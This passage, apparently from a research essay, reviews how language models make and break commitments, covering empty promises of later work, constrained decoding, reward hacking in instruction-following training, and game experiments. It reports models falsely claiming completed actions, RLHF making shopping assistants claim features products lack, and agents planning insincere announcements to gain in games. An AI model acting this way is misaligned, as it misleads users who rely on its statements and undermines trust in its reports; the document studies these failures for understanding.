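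Users of OpenAI's own forum describe similar cases. In *ChatGPT promises to come back but never does*, Andrew reports that GPT-4o repeatedly said it would return with finished code. *Let me get working on that for you* describes a user waiting 20 minutes before learning that ChatGPT couldn't work in the background. *Lying and false promises day after day* describes a user being told repeatedly that an audio transcript would be ready the next day. These posts don't show how often this happens, but they are clear examples of ChatGPT offering to finish work later when users wanted it done immediately.

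Tang and colleagues call a promise of later action an empty commitment if the agent's tools and runtime provide no way to carry it out when its condition is met and within the promised time. This depends on whether the agent can act after its turn, schedule something, remember across conversations, or pass work to other people. A promise that depends on the user's next message, such as "once you send the file, I'll review it", doesn't count as empty, because the model will run again when the user writes.

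An empty commitment can fail in three ways, depending on what is missing:

| Promise | Type of failure | What would make it feasible |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll remind you tomorrow" | Temporal: the agent won't be running | A scheduler or reminder tool |
| "I'll remember that next time" | Capability: no tool does this | Memory across conversations |
| "I'll email you the summary" | Capability: no tool does this | An email tool |
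| "A colleague will call you back" | Agentive: someone else must act | A way to pass the case to staff |

A feasible promise still needs a tool call. If the agent has a reminder tool and says "I'll remind you at 9 am" without using it, the promise is unanchored, and no reminder will come. If the agent says "Done! Reminder set" without having made the call, Tang and colleagues treat that as a separate failure, a false action claim.

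Whether a model can keep a promise to work after the reply therefore depends on the product. ChatGPT gained scheduled tasks in January 2025, and Willison (2025), a software developer, got it to print the feature's instructions, which tell the model to use a tool called "automations". Developers can also have a model work on a long request in the background through OpenAI's interface. In OpenAI's example, the developer's program turns on a background setting and then checks every two seconds whether the response is ready. Neither process starts just because the model says it will do the work.

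### How often models make empty commitments

Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later delivery and memory across conversations. They gave these to models in five setups. One had no tools, one had basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, and the other three each added a scheduler, a memory or a ticket system for human staff to the basic tools. In half the runs, the system prompt briefly described what the model could do after its turn. In the other half, the tools were the only indication of this. The replies were not scripted, so any promise came from the model, but every request invited one.

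With no tools and no description, four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters made empty commitments in 37.2% of replies and falsely claimed that something was done in 8.7%. The combined failure rate was 45.9%, ranging from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 9B to 59.7% for Ministral 3 14B. In another 41.2% of replies, the models openly declined or told users how to get the result themselves, so they were often able to respond appropriately.

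Basic tools lowered the failure rate to 32.8%, although none of them let the model act later. Adding a scheduler lowered it to 14.8%, while memory and tickets lowered it only to 28.8% and 23.7%. Each addition mostly removed the failures it directly addressed. With a scheduler, the models could keep a promise to remind someone tomorrow, but they still promised to send emails.

A model told to act as customer support for a utility company failed less often (in 30.6% of replies with no tools) but made more promises on behalf of others. About 27% of its commitments were empty because they depended on a colleague or team to act, compared with 1.3% for the general assistant.

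With the scheduler, 7.6% of the promises that needed a tool call were unanchored. This excludes replies that mainly asked for missing information, such as what time to send the reminder. The rate varied by model and tool. Gemma 4 12B made no unanchored promises with the scheduler, but Qwen3.5 9B promised to remember things without saving them in 29.7% of the cases where it had a memory tool and needed to use it.

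OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, tested separately, failed in 4.4% of replies when it had no tools and never falsely claimed to have completed an action. When it had a scheduler, 1.2% of its promises were unanchored, and the confidence interval includes zero. It usually declined or asked a question before acting. Each test ended after one reply, so the results don't show whether the model would have set the reminder once the user answered.

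GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own. The two people who checked its judgments labelled only replies from the open-weight models, so nobody checked the 4.4% figure, which may be too low. Lenient self-judging alone is still unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. GPT-6.1 Sol counted too many failures for the open-weight models. The two people confirmed only 69% of the failures it flagged in the sample, mostly because it had mistaken honest refusals or questions for promises. After removing the disputed cases, Tang and colleagues estimated that the open-weight failure rate was at least 31.5%.

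The benchmark also exaggerates how common these promises are in everyday use. More than half the requests came from templates, and when the model had no tools, 51.7% of replies to these failed, compared with 26.2% for requests taken from voice-assistant commands. When the researchers searched chat logs from 2023 and 2024, the checker found 2.7 empty commitments per 1,000 replies, but people confirmed only 7 of the 49 they reviewed. Many of the others were promises inside stories or emails that the user had asked for. Adjusting for this gives a rate of about 0.4 per 1,000, in a period when few users asked chatbots to do anything later.

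None of these figures covers the TechRadar case very well. Every request in the benchmark is for something to happen later, but the TechRadar writer asked for a spreadsheet and got a promise of future work instead. The low rate for GPT-6.1 Sol therefore doesn't establish how often strong models postpone work that a user wants now.

### Three fixes and their costs

Tang and colleagues tried three ways of reducing these failures. In the simplest, they gave the model the description of the runtime. For example, they told a model with no tools that it ran only when the user sent a message. In the second, they instructed the model to call the right tool immediately or say plainly that the task was impossible. In the third, the checker flagged bad replies and the same model rewrote them before the user saw them.

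A fix that makes a model refuse every request would eliminate empty commitments, so the researchers also measured how often models refused requests they could have fulfilled. The table shows changes in percentage points for the open-weight models.

| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the runtime | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
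| Instruct the model to call a tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Describing the runtime turned many empty promises into honest refusals when the model had no tools, but it hardly changed the share of empty promises when a scheduler was available. A model that knows it can't act between messages doesn't necessarily use a tool that would let it. Although the instructions directly addressed using the scheduler, models refused to set reminders that they could have set.

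Rewriting has the best results in the table, but the comparison favours it because the same checker selected replies for rewriting and scored the results. A rewrite could therefore score well by satisfying the checker while still misleading a person. Rewriting also had a larger drawback with the memory tool, where needless refusals rose by 5 points.

The rewriting step also left the tool calls unchanged. If a model had promised a reminder without creating one, the corrected reply would no longer include the promise, and the user would know to set an alarm. But the model still wouldn't have set the reminder, even though it had a tool to do so.

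## Enforcing a commitment from outside the model

Rewriting a flagged promise corrects the text after the model has written it. Developers can also block unwanted tokens while the model writes, reject whole drafts, or train the model against an automatic checker. In research on these methods, the requirement nearly always comes from a developer or experimenter. To enforce a constraint the model announces itself, such as the three-point promise, software would first have to turn the model's sentence into a rule it can apply.

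### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding needs a formal description of the allowed texts. This can be a grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid texts, or a schema, which lists the fields that a piece of data must contain. Most schemas describe JSON, a standard format for passing data between programs. For each new token, the software takes four steps:

1. It works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text, given what the model has written so far.
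2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It picks one of the remaining tokens in the usual way.

The method works without retraining the model, but it needs the model's probabilities. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that outsiders therefore couldn't use it on models behind OpenAI's interface. OpenAI has since built it into its own products. Most of the programming difficulty arises because a model's tokens don't line up with the units of the grammar, as *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes. For example, a ban on "however" must also block "how" followed by "ever".

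Blocking tokens one at a time can change the meaning of a model's reply. Suppose a user offers a model a favour, and the software requires a three-token reply that ends in "thanks". In this invented example, the model begins with "Sure" 80% of the time and "No" 20% of the time, and a comma always follows. Without blocking, the next token would be "thanks" 1% of the time after "Sure," and half the time after "No,". About 93% of the replies that ended in "thanks" would therefore be "No, thanks". If the software blocks every other token in the third position, 80% of the replies are "Sure, thanks".

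| Reply | Writing freely | Writing freely, valid replies only | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure, thanks" | 0.8% | 7% | 80% |
| "No, thanks" | 10% | 93% | 20% |
| Anything else | 89.2% | 0% | 0% |

If the model wrote freely and the software kept only the valid replies, 93% of them would decline the favour, but with constrained decoding, 80% accept it. The software doesn't change the probabilities of the two openings, because either can still lead to a valid reply. It then forces "thanks" after whichever one the model picked.

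*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same effect with strings of five binary digits. Its grammar allows 00000 and all 16 strings that begin with 1. If the model picks each digit at random, each valid string should have a probability of 1/17, but constrained decoding produces 00000 half the time.

Multiplying each allowed token's probability by the chance that the model would then finish a valid text corrects the distribution exactly. For the favour, that gives 0.8 × 0.01 for "Sure" and 0.2 × 0.5 for "No", which restores the 7% and 93% after rescaling. Calculating this chance for real text requires considering every possible continuation, so Özgü and colleagues trained a small predictor to estimate it. Across their test grammars, the KL divergence from the correct distribution was four to five times lower than with plain blocking, and generation took at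 most 1.25 times as long. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model while the constraint is active, using rewards for the complete text.

The distortion should be small for a ban on "however", because the model can usually write "but" at the same point. It should be larger for a required ending, since the software may impose the ending only after the model has written text that leads to a different one.

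### Speed and coverage

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six constrained-decoding tools on about 10,000 real schemas. The table shows the median time per token on one set of schemas, and how often the output was valid on an easy set and a hard set.

| Tool | Time per token | Valid, easy schemas | Valid, hard schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 ms | 65% | 13% |
| Guidance | 6.4 ms | 86% | 41% |
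| llama.cpp | 30.0 ms | 75% | 39% |
| Outlines | 30.3 ms | 59% | 3% |
| XGrammar | measured separately | 79% | 28% |
| OpenAI | not measured | 29% | 9% |

Guidance was faster than unconstrained generation because it can fill in some of the text that the rules dictate without running the model. The Guidance project also hosts the benchmark, which is a reason for some caution about its lead. OpenAI's tool, which ran on a different model from the others, scored low because it rejected most schemas. It accepted only 9% of the hard ones, but its output was valid for all the hard schemas it accepted.

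When a tool rejects a schema, the developer at least learns that there is a problem. XGrammar rejected few schemas, but it allowed invalid output at least once in 38 of the 45 feature categories in a standard test suite. Outlines often took between 40 seconds and ten minutes to process limits on the number of items in a list, which a developer would need to enforce "exactly three points".

These results are from early 2025, and speed now seems to be less of an obstacle. In *STAGE* (2026), constrained decoding added about 9% to the median response time and reduced throughput by 15%. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports throughput close to that of unconstrained writing, after some preparation for each grammar.

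### Whether strict formats harm reasoning

Tam, Wu and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON, and that stricter formats generally did more harm. Kurt disputed this in *Say What You Mean*, writing on behalf of .txt, a company that sells structured generation. He blamed poor prompts and badly designed schemas. Dylan Castillo agreed in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024) that the original study had major flaws, but still concluded that requiring structure can make models perform worse.

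Geng and colleagues used Kurt's prompts and found that constrained decoding slightly improved accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B solved 80.1% of grade-school maths problems without it and between 81.6% and 83.8% with it. Their schema put a field for reasoning before the answer, which matters because the model would otherwise have to answer without first working through the problem.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it by blocking tokens. Six open-weight models answered 61.5% of questions correctly when they wrote freely, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when software also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from the request. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not make the answers more accurate.

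Three of the four closed models that Lee and colleagues tested scored almost as well when the prompt asked for a format. One of these, GPT-5.4 nano, still lost 59 points on maths when software forced it to write XML, another data format. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." This did not happen with JSON, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI trained the model mainly on that format.

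Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that formats do harm when a model is already near its limits. On hard competition maths, a prompt that asked for detailed JSON left Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about 89% but reduced Claude Haiku 4.5 from 88.7% to 52.5%. Haiku scored 80.7% when asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose. Much of Haiku's loss came from running out of output tokens, but GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even with a limit four times as high. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on harder problems, a difference of only seven answers out of 133.

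Lee and colleagues found no loss in performance for Haiku 4.5 on maths, which seems to contradict Fan. The most likely reason is that their schemas differed. Lee and colleagues required only reasoning and an answer, whereas Fan also required the model to restate the problem, list the known values, describe its approach and verify each step. Together, the two papers suggest that a simple format reduces a strong model's performance only a little, but that an elaborate one can greatly reduce a weaker model's.

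Both papers recommend that the model reason first and format afterwards. In Lee and colleagues' tests, writing a free answer and then reformatting it significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with answering directly in the format, and worsened it in two. Fan recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss in a similar way. Developers still need to test their own model, because constrained decoding can raise or lower accuracy. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), it raised one weak model's accuracy from 0% to 75% but cut the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes 4 405B, a large open-weight model, from 92.5% to 35.0%.

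### Drafting, checking and retrying

Software can also let the model write freely, test the finished draft and ask for another if it fails. If each draft has a chance p of passing and the drafts are independent, the chance that at least one of n drafts passes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.3, five drafts give 83% and ten give 97%.

Retrying usually works less well than this in practice because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose a model passes 60% of the time on half of its requests and never on the other half. Its average is still 30%, but five drafts produce a valid text for only 49% of requests, and more drafts can't raise that above 50%. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most of the models they sampled succeeded on the same easy prompts and failed on the same hard ones, so switching to a different model may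 not help much. Retrying does still help. *VerIF* (2025) reports that two small models' success rates on IFEval were more than 20% higher with 64 drafts than with one.

At temperature 0, retrying the same prompt gives essentially the same draft. Keeping the failed draft in the conversation can also lead the model to repeat it. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a mobile word game in which a small model often proposed a word again after being told it had been rejected. The model did better when the software explained the problem, for example that the word had seven letters instead of five, and listed the words already rejected.

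Software that discards each failed draft and starts afresh avoids the distortion of constrained decoding. In the example of the favour, 93% of the accepted replies would decline, which is the correct proportion. But only 10.8% of drafts would be valid, so the software would need about nine drafts for each reply. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reduces this waste by recording openings that have already proved invalid and ruling them out in later drafts, which leaves the relative odds of the valid texts unchanged.

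The checker must apply a definite test to the finished text, so the developer must first decide details such as whether a hyphenated term counts as one word. Mistakes by the checker also limit what retrying can achieve. Suppose 30% of drafts are good, and the checker accepts all of these along with 10% of the bad ones. It then accepts 37% of drafts, and 19% of those are bad. Generating more drafts makes it more likely that the checker accepts one, but it doesn't reduce that 19%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves a general version of both points for multi-step reasoning.

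### Training on constraints that software can check

A checker can also provide the reward during training. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a program counts how many of the constraints each one meets, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. Pyatkin and colleagues used this method on Tülu 3 8B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI. They tested the trained model on IFEval, whose 25 kinds of constraint were part of the training, and on their new benchmark IFBench, whose 58 kinds were not.

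The model's score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. The training therefore carried over to unfamiliar constraints, although the model still failed more than half of them. Performance also depended partly on the numerical limits used in training. For example, models trained with maximums of 20 to 40 sentences did worse with maximums of 1 to 20 than models whose training had included those lower limits.

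The same training lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general response quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. In an extreme case, a user asked how a flower shop should price its pots to maximise profit, and also required certain keywords, highlighted text and at least 972 words. The trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never addressed the question.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured this problem in five setups with small models. Training raised the average IFBench score from 27.0% to 44.9%, but the average quality rating from another model fell from 4.5 to 3.0 on a scale of 1 to 10. Widely used models have this problem too. When a request required exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", although it had answered the same request well without that constraint.

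Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because an odd constraint can make any answer worse and the rating does not account for the constraint. But quality also fell by 1.3 points on prompts where the model had already met the constraints before training, so the training made those answers worse without improving compliance.

When Pyatkin and colleagues added a second reward for general quality, AlpacaEval rose back to 31.6, but IFBench dropped to 30, which erased most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints. Yoon and colleagues give a bonus only to responses to which the original model assigns about the same probability as its own answers to the request. With this method, quality averaged 4.6 and the IFBench score was 34.6%, which keeps a little under half of the gain.

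IFBench scores have risen a lot since 2025, when leading models such as Claude Sonnet 4 scored below 50%. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* ranks Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%. The ranking doesn't follow general ability. In May 2026, Ai2 reported 75.9% for GPT-5.5 but 54.3% to 58.6% for three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, which was near the top in overall capability. Among the leading models that Yoon and colleagues tested, those with higher IFBench scores tended to give worse answers, so a high score doesn't clearly benefit users.

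None of this training rewarded models for keeping their own promises. If it had, a model could have earned the reward by promising only easy things, such as using at least one comma.

### Properties that a program can't test

All three methods depend on a test that software can run. A program can count three points and 120 words, search for "however" and compare the last words with "That is all", but it can't check whether a summary is fair. A schema can require a field for the main objection to an argument, but the model can still fill it with a weak objection or one that nobody made.

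Even for simple facts, form is much easier to get right than content. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, asked 21 models to extract information from documents into JSON. GPT-5.4's output fitted the schema in 99.3% of cases, but only 79.8% of its values were right. The scoring is strict, since "United States" counts as wrong where the expected value is "American", but many errors were real. One model described a "country music artist" as an "American country music artist", which the source didn't support and no schema would catch. Developers can use a second model to judge whether summaries are fair, but it will accept some unfair ones, and training a model to satisfy it would reward those too.

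When constrained decoding enforces a commitment, the result depends on the whole system, not just the model. If software blocks a fourth point and prevents the reply from ending after two, the reply will have three points whether or not the model promised three. The commitment is then kept 100% of the time, but stating it has no effect. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) treats such results as a property of the model, prompt, schema and software together. Retrying is a mixed case because the model wrote the accepted draft but may have needed many attempts. Training changes the model itself, so a trained model can keep the commitment without outside enforcement, though its answer may be useless.

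Enforcement software can make a model that would break a promise 90% of the time look identical to one that would break it 1% of the time. Someone who just needs a valid form with the right contents has little reason to care, but the difference is essential to a researcher, and it would reappear if someone used the models without the software. Researchers can still detect it by recording how much probability the software removes at each step, or how often the first draft fails. In one set of tasks in *UnpredictaBench* (2026), Llama 3.2 1B needed at least one retry on 68.6% of calls and GPT-5.4 on 0.0%, a gap that the accepted outputs alone would not show.

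## Whether a broken commitment is dishonest

A model that promises 120 words and writes 150 has broken its commitment, but it has not necessarily been dishonest. It may have lost count, picked the number arbitrarily, or already planned a longer reply when it made the promise. The rate at which a model keeps its commitments does not distinguish between these cases.

### What a promise requires

In *What is a Speech Act?*, Searle (1965) treats promising as an act governed by rules, like moving a knight in chess, and sets out the conditions for doing it properly. The speaker must say they will do something that the hearer wants them to do and that they wouldn't obviously do anyway. They must also intend to do it, and intend their words to oblige them to do it.

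The parts of the three-point promise meet these conditions to different degrees. A user who asked for a short list probably wants three points, but few users care whether a reply ends with "That is all". If nobody asked for that ending, announcing it is closer to describing the reply than promising it. The promise to avoid "however" also barely qualifies, because in the invented figures 96% of replies avoided the word without any promise. Searle's condition that the act not be obvious in advance is much like subtracting a baseline from the keeping rate.

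Searle's list doesn't separately require that the speaker be able to do the act, perhaps because people who intend to do something normally think they can. Mendoza objects in *Reply to John Searle's Conjunctive Conditions for Non-defective Promising* that a sincere promise can still be defective, because sincerity doesn't guarantee that the promised act is possible. A model's promise to write a seahorse emoji is an example, since the model is set to produce the emoji but no token for it exists.

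A promise differs from a forecast in what has to change when words and events don't match. Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down everything he takes. If both lists include bacon but the man actually bought pork chops, the detective can correct his list by crossing out "bacon". The shopper can't fix his mistake that way, because his purchases were supposed to match the list.

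If a model says it will make three points and then makes only two, the error is in the opening if that was a forecast, but in the text that follows if it was a promise. A model that rewrites its opening to match the finished text, as DiffusionGemma could, treats its promise as a forecast.

These distinctions separate several cases that look alike to someone who only counts the words:

| Case | The model's state when it wrote "120 words" | Was it dishonest? |
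|---|---|---|
| False forecast | It estimated its usual length and was wrong | No, unless it overstated its confidence |
| Sincere promise, later broken | It was aiming for 120 | Not when it made the promise |
| Insincere promise | It was already set on a longer reply | Yes, even if the reply happens to have 120 words |
| Groundless promise | It had settled on no length and had no basis for the number | Disputed |

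A model that breaks a sincere promise can still be dishonest afterwards, for example by ending with a false word count or reporting tests it never ran.

### Whether a model can promise at all

The best argument against machine promises rests on intention and obligation. Searle argues that we can treat marks as communication only if we suppose that a being with intentions made them. If we learned that water erosion had produced what look like Mayan hieroglyphs, there would be nothing to decipher. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) criticise chatbots' honesty, but even they write in *Correction*, an amendment to their article on ChatGPT, that they aren't confident that chatbots have any intentions.

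The requirement of obligation is even harder for a model to meet. A person who breaks a promise can be blamed, can make amends and has a reputation to lose. A chatbot may not remember the conversation, and it has nothing of its own to compensate the user with. On this view, "I'll remind you tomorrow" is the output of a product, and the company that runs the product owes the user a reminder, if anyone does.

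The opposing case starts from Searle's own account of rules. He compares asking how a promise can create an obligation to asking how a touchdown can create six points. In both cases, a rule makes one thing count as another. He also holds that insincere speakers still make promises, because they express an intention even though they don't have it. If saying "I'll remind you tomorrow" counts as promising whatever the speaker intends, perhaps it also counts when a model writes it.

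Users act on such statements. The TechRadar writer waited for a spreadsheet because ChatGPT had said one was coming. Relying on a statement can also be reasonable when nothing enforces it. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of models bought resources from a shared pool. When their goals conflicted strongly, they earned 18.0% of the best possible joint reward if they couldn't talk and 63.2% if they could exchange non-binding messages first.

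However, reliance alone doesn't show that a broken commitment is dishonest. People rely on train timetables, but a timetable isn't dishonest because a train runs late. Searle's rules also apply to speakers who could have had the intention they expressed, and it is disputed whether a model is such a speaker.

The argument about obligation matters for deciding who should compensate the user, but it matters less for honesty. Honesty depends on whether the statement matched what the model was set to do or had reason to expect. A model can have a plan in the thin sense used here, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it prepared a line to end in "rabbit". A statement that contradicts such a plan is misleading, whether or not the model can have obligations.

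### Talk that ignores the truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech produced without regard for whether it is true, which is neither honest nor a lie. A liar misrepresents the facts or their own beliefs. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's view that a bullshitter instead deceives people about "his enterprise", or what he is really up to.

Hicks and colleagues apply this idea to ChatGPT. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. The soft kind fits groundless promises well, and applying it to a model doesn't require settling whether the model has intentions. A model may open with "Here are three points" because replies to similar questions often do, and it would have written the sentence whether or not three points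 followed.

Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, argues that models can bullshit but don't have to. On her account, a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether its answer is true. By that standard, a model that says "This will take 120 words" is bullshitting unless it has checked, for example by drafting the reply and counting the words. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"*, a post on Springer Nature's research site, presents the objection that Frankfurt's concept of bullshit applies only to agents that can know things, and that language models can't. That may rule out the word, but researchers can still measure whether a model's statements vary with the evidence.

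Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured it by comparing what a model claims with what it seems to believe. For each statement, they estimate the belief p from the probability that the model gives to "true" in a multiple-choice question. They then record whether the model claims the statement is true when it talks to a user. Their index is

BI = 1 − |r|, with r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q)).

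Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements it claims are true, μ₀ is the average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true.

Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01, which indicates sincerity. If it reverses every claim, r is −0.99. The index is still 0.01 because a liar's claims also depend on its beliefs, but the negative sign of r indicates lying. If it claims that only the first and last statements are true, r is 0 and the index is 1, which indicates indifference.

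They used the index to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. Their models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, acted as shopping assistants and were trained for users' immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that a product had the feature the user wanted.

| What the assistant had been told | Before training | After training |
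|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285. According to Liang and colleagues, the training mostly left the model's beliefs intact but made its claims depend less on those beliefs. These are small, old models with unusually narrow training, so the size of the change is weak evidence about current assistants.

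The claims were also about products, not the model's own future text, but the mechanism could plausibly affect promises too. A user who rates a reply straight away will probably prefer "I'll have it ready tomorrow" to "I can't do that", because the promise hasn't failed yet. Training on those ratings would then reward the model for promising, whether or not it could deliver.

The same index could be calculated for promises, with p as the model's estimate of its chance of keeping each one. But it would fail for the most indifferent model possible, one that promises everything it is asked for, because r can't be calculated when there are no refusals to average.

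### Telling error, indifference and deceit apart

A single broken promise rarely shows why the model broke it. Experimenters can learn more by changing the circumstances and watching whether the promises or the breaches change:

| Test | If the cause is error | If it is indifference | If it is deceit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model beforehand that it can't do the task | It stops promising | It promises as often as before | It still promises if promising pays |
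| Remove any gain from breaking the promise | Breaches continue | Breaches continue | Breaches become rarer |
| Compare the promise with a private plan | They match | They are unrelated | They conflict |

The results won't always be this clear. In Tang and colleagues' tests of empty commitments, describing the runtime to models without tools eliminated almost half of the failures. In those cases, the models had probably been mistaken about what they could do. The remaining failures could reflect indifference, but small models also overlook plain instructions, so they may have missed the description.

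The broken commitments in the negotiations that Yao and colleagues studied look more like error than deceit. Each model had private projects that needed certain resources. The two models in a pair exchanged up to five messages each before buying, and if their combined purchases exceeded the supply of any resource, both got nothing. All the models could find the best joint plan when they worked alone with full information, but pairs often missed it, partly because they lost track of commitments from earlier turns. Pairs exceeded the supply in 15.7% of rounds. These rounds are hard to explain as successful deceit, since neither model gained anything. But they were more common when the models' goals conflicted (24.7%) than when their goals were compatible (6.9%), so some may have been failed attempts to take more than agreed.

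### Announcements that someone else assigned

Games with payoffs can be used to test whether models break promises for gain. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* tested nine models on six games for groups of three to five, though the other players did not exist and the experimenters wrote the announcements. In one game, each of three fishers takes up to five fish from a lake, and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds nine. The model read in its prompt what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, then chose its actual move. It was instructed to maximise its payout.

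The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios on average, from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Judging whether this shows widespread dishonesty requires comparing it with the rate for a player that completely ignored its announcement. Because the experiment covered every possible announcement, such a player would still match its own sometimes by chance. It would depart from it in half the scenarios of the three games with two options and five-sixths of those in the three games with six options, which averages 66.7%, the same as GPT-5 mini's rate. Most of the models departed less often than this, so their announcements probably had some influence on them.

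Some departures also helped everyone. In one scenario, the model has announced two fish and the others have announced eight between them, so keeping its word would destroy the lake, while catching one fish instead would save it. The models took profitable departures 72.9% of the time when doing so did not harm the group, compared with 38.4% when it did. The difference could reflect some concern for the group, but the two kinds of opportunity mostly arose in different games.

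GPT-5.1 then judged whether the models' explanations showed awareness of the broken announcement. In about half of the 20,428 cases, the explanation never mentioned it. In about 16%, the model acknowledged breaking a promise or discussed the announcement strategically. Omission rates varied widely between models, with GPT-5 mini at 83% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 26%. GPT-5 mini's omission and departure rates together fit well with indifference to the announcement, but it's reasonable to be indifferent to an announcement that somebody else wrote.

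A model may have intended to break its word even if its explanation doesn't mention that intent. The model was asked for only "brief reasoning", and a short justification can leave out most of what affected a choice. Some companies also filter the reasoning that outsiders can see. A preference can also settle in a model's hidden states before any text expresses it, as in the experiments on yes-or-no sums.

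Explanations can also give motives that the model can't have had. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it had announced zero fish "to encourage others to catch more", although the experimenters had chosen that announcement. The judge gave this explanation its highest score for awareness. In another case, Qwen3-30B caught five fish after announcing none, but its explanation argued for keeping its word. The recorded move was the most common choice over five attempts, so the explanation may come from an attempt in which the model made a different move.

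### Announcements that the models made themselves

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote their own announcements in the same six games. Each of five agents first wrote a private plan stating its intended move and what it would tell the others. The agents then made their announcements in turn, saw everyone's, and chose their moves. They played ten rounds per trial and saw the results of each round before the next.

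If an agent plans one move, announces another and then makes the planned move, it has made an insincere promise, at least judging by its written plan. If it announces the planned move and then does something else, it has changed course. The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in groups where all five used the same model. The figures in brackets give the share of those broken announcements that had already differed from the agent's plan.

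| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| Going to a bar that may be crowded | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Fishing from a shared lake | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteering to bear a cost | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Paying into a common pool | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
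| Matching effort on a project | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

The average across these 18 conditions is 49%. That is somewhat lower than with assigned announcements, but the models and rules differed, so we can't tell from these experiments whether models keep their own promises better than assigned ones. In 13 of the 17 conditions with any broken announcements, most of them followed a written plan to announce one thing and do another, which neither error nor indifference explains.

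Gain explains only some of the broken commitments. In the restaurant game, each of five diners chooses a cheap or an expensive dish, and they split the bill. The GPT agents mostly ordered expensive dishes after announcing something else and earned 2.00 each. The Llama agents announced expensive dishes but ordered cheap ones, and earned 2.99 each. The Llama agents' announcements were false, but their choices benefited the group.

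False announcements lowered the earnings of agents that believed them. In the restaurant game, a single Llama agent among four GPT agents earned 0.82 a round, against 2.37 for the others. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02, against 2.62 for the others. Shi and colleagues attribute these gaps to Llama treating announcements as commitments while the other models treated them as cheap talk.

Experience often made announcements more accurate. In the restaurant game, Claude agents playing among themselves broke every announcement in the first round but only 6% in the second. In mixed groups of Claude and GPT agents, most agents at first announced cheap dishes and ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round, they still ordered expensive dishes but announced them truthfully. They had become honest by changing their words to match their actions, as Anscombe's detective would.

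The design encouraged bluffing. The prompts instructed agents to maximise their outcome and to state separately what they would do and what they would say, and stressed that the final choice was private. Many people would bluff under those rules without thinking of it as lying. Shi and colleagues also warn that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the move, although the plan stayed in the agent's input and could shape later steps. The experiment therefore shows that these models can plan insincere promises when a game rewards strategy, but not how often an assistant makes such promises to a user.

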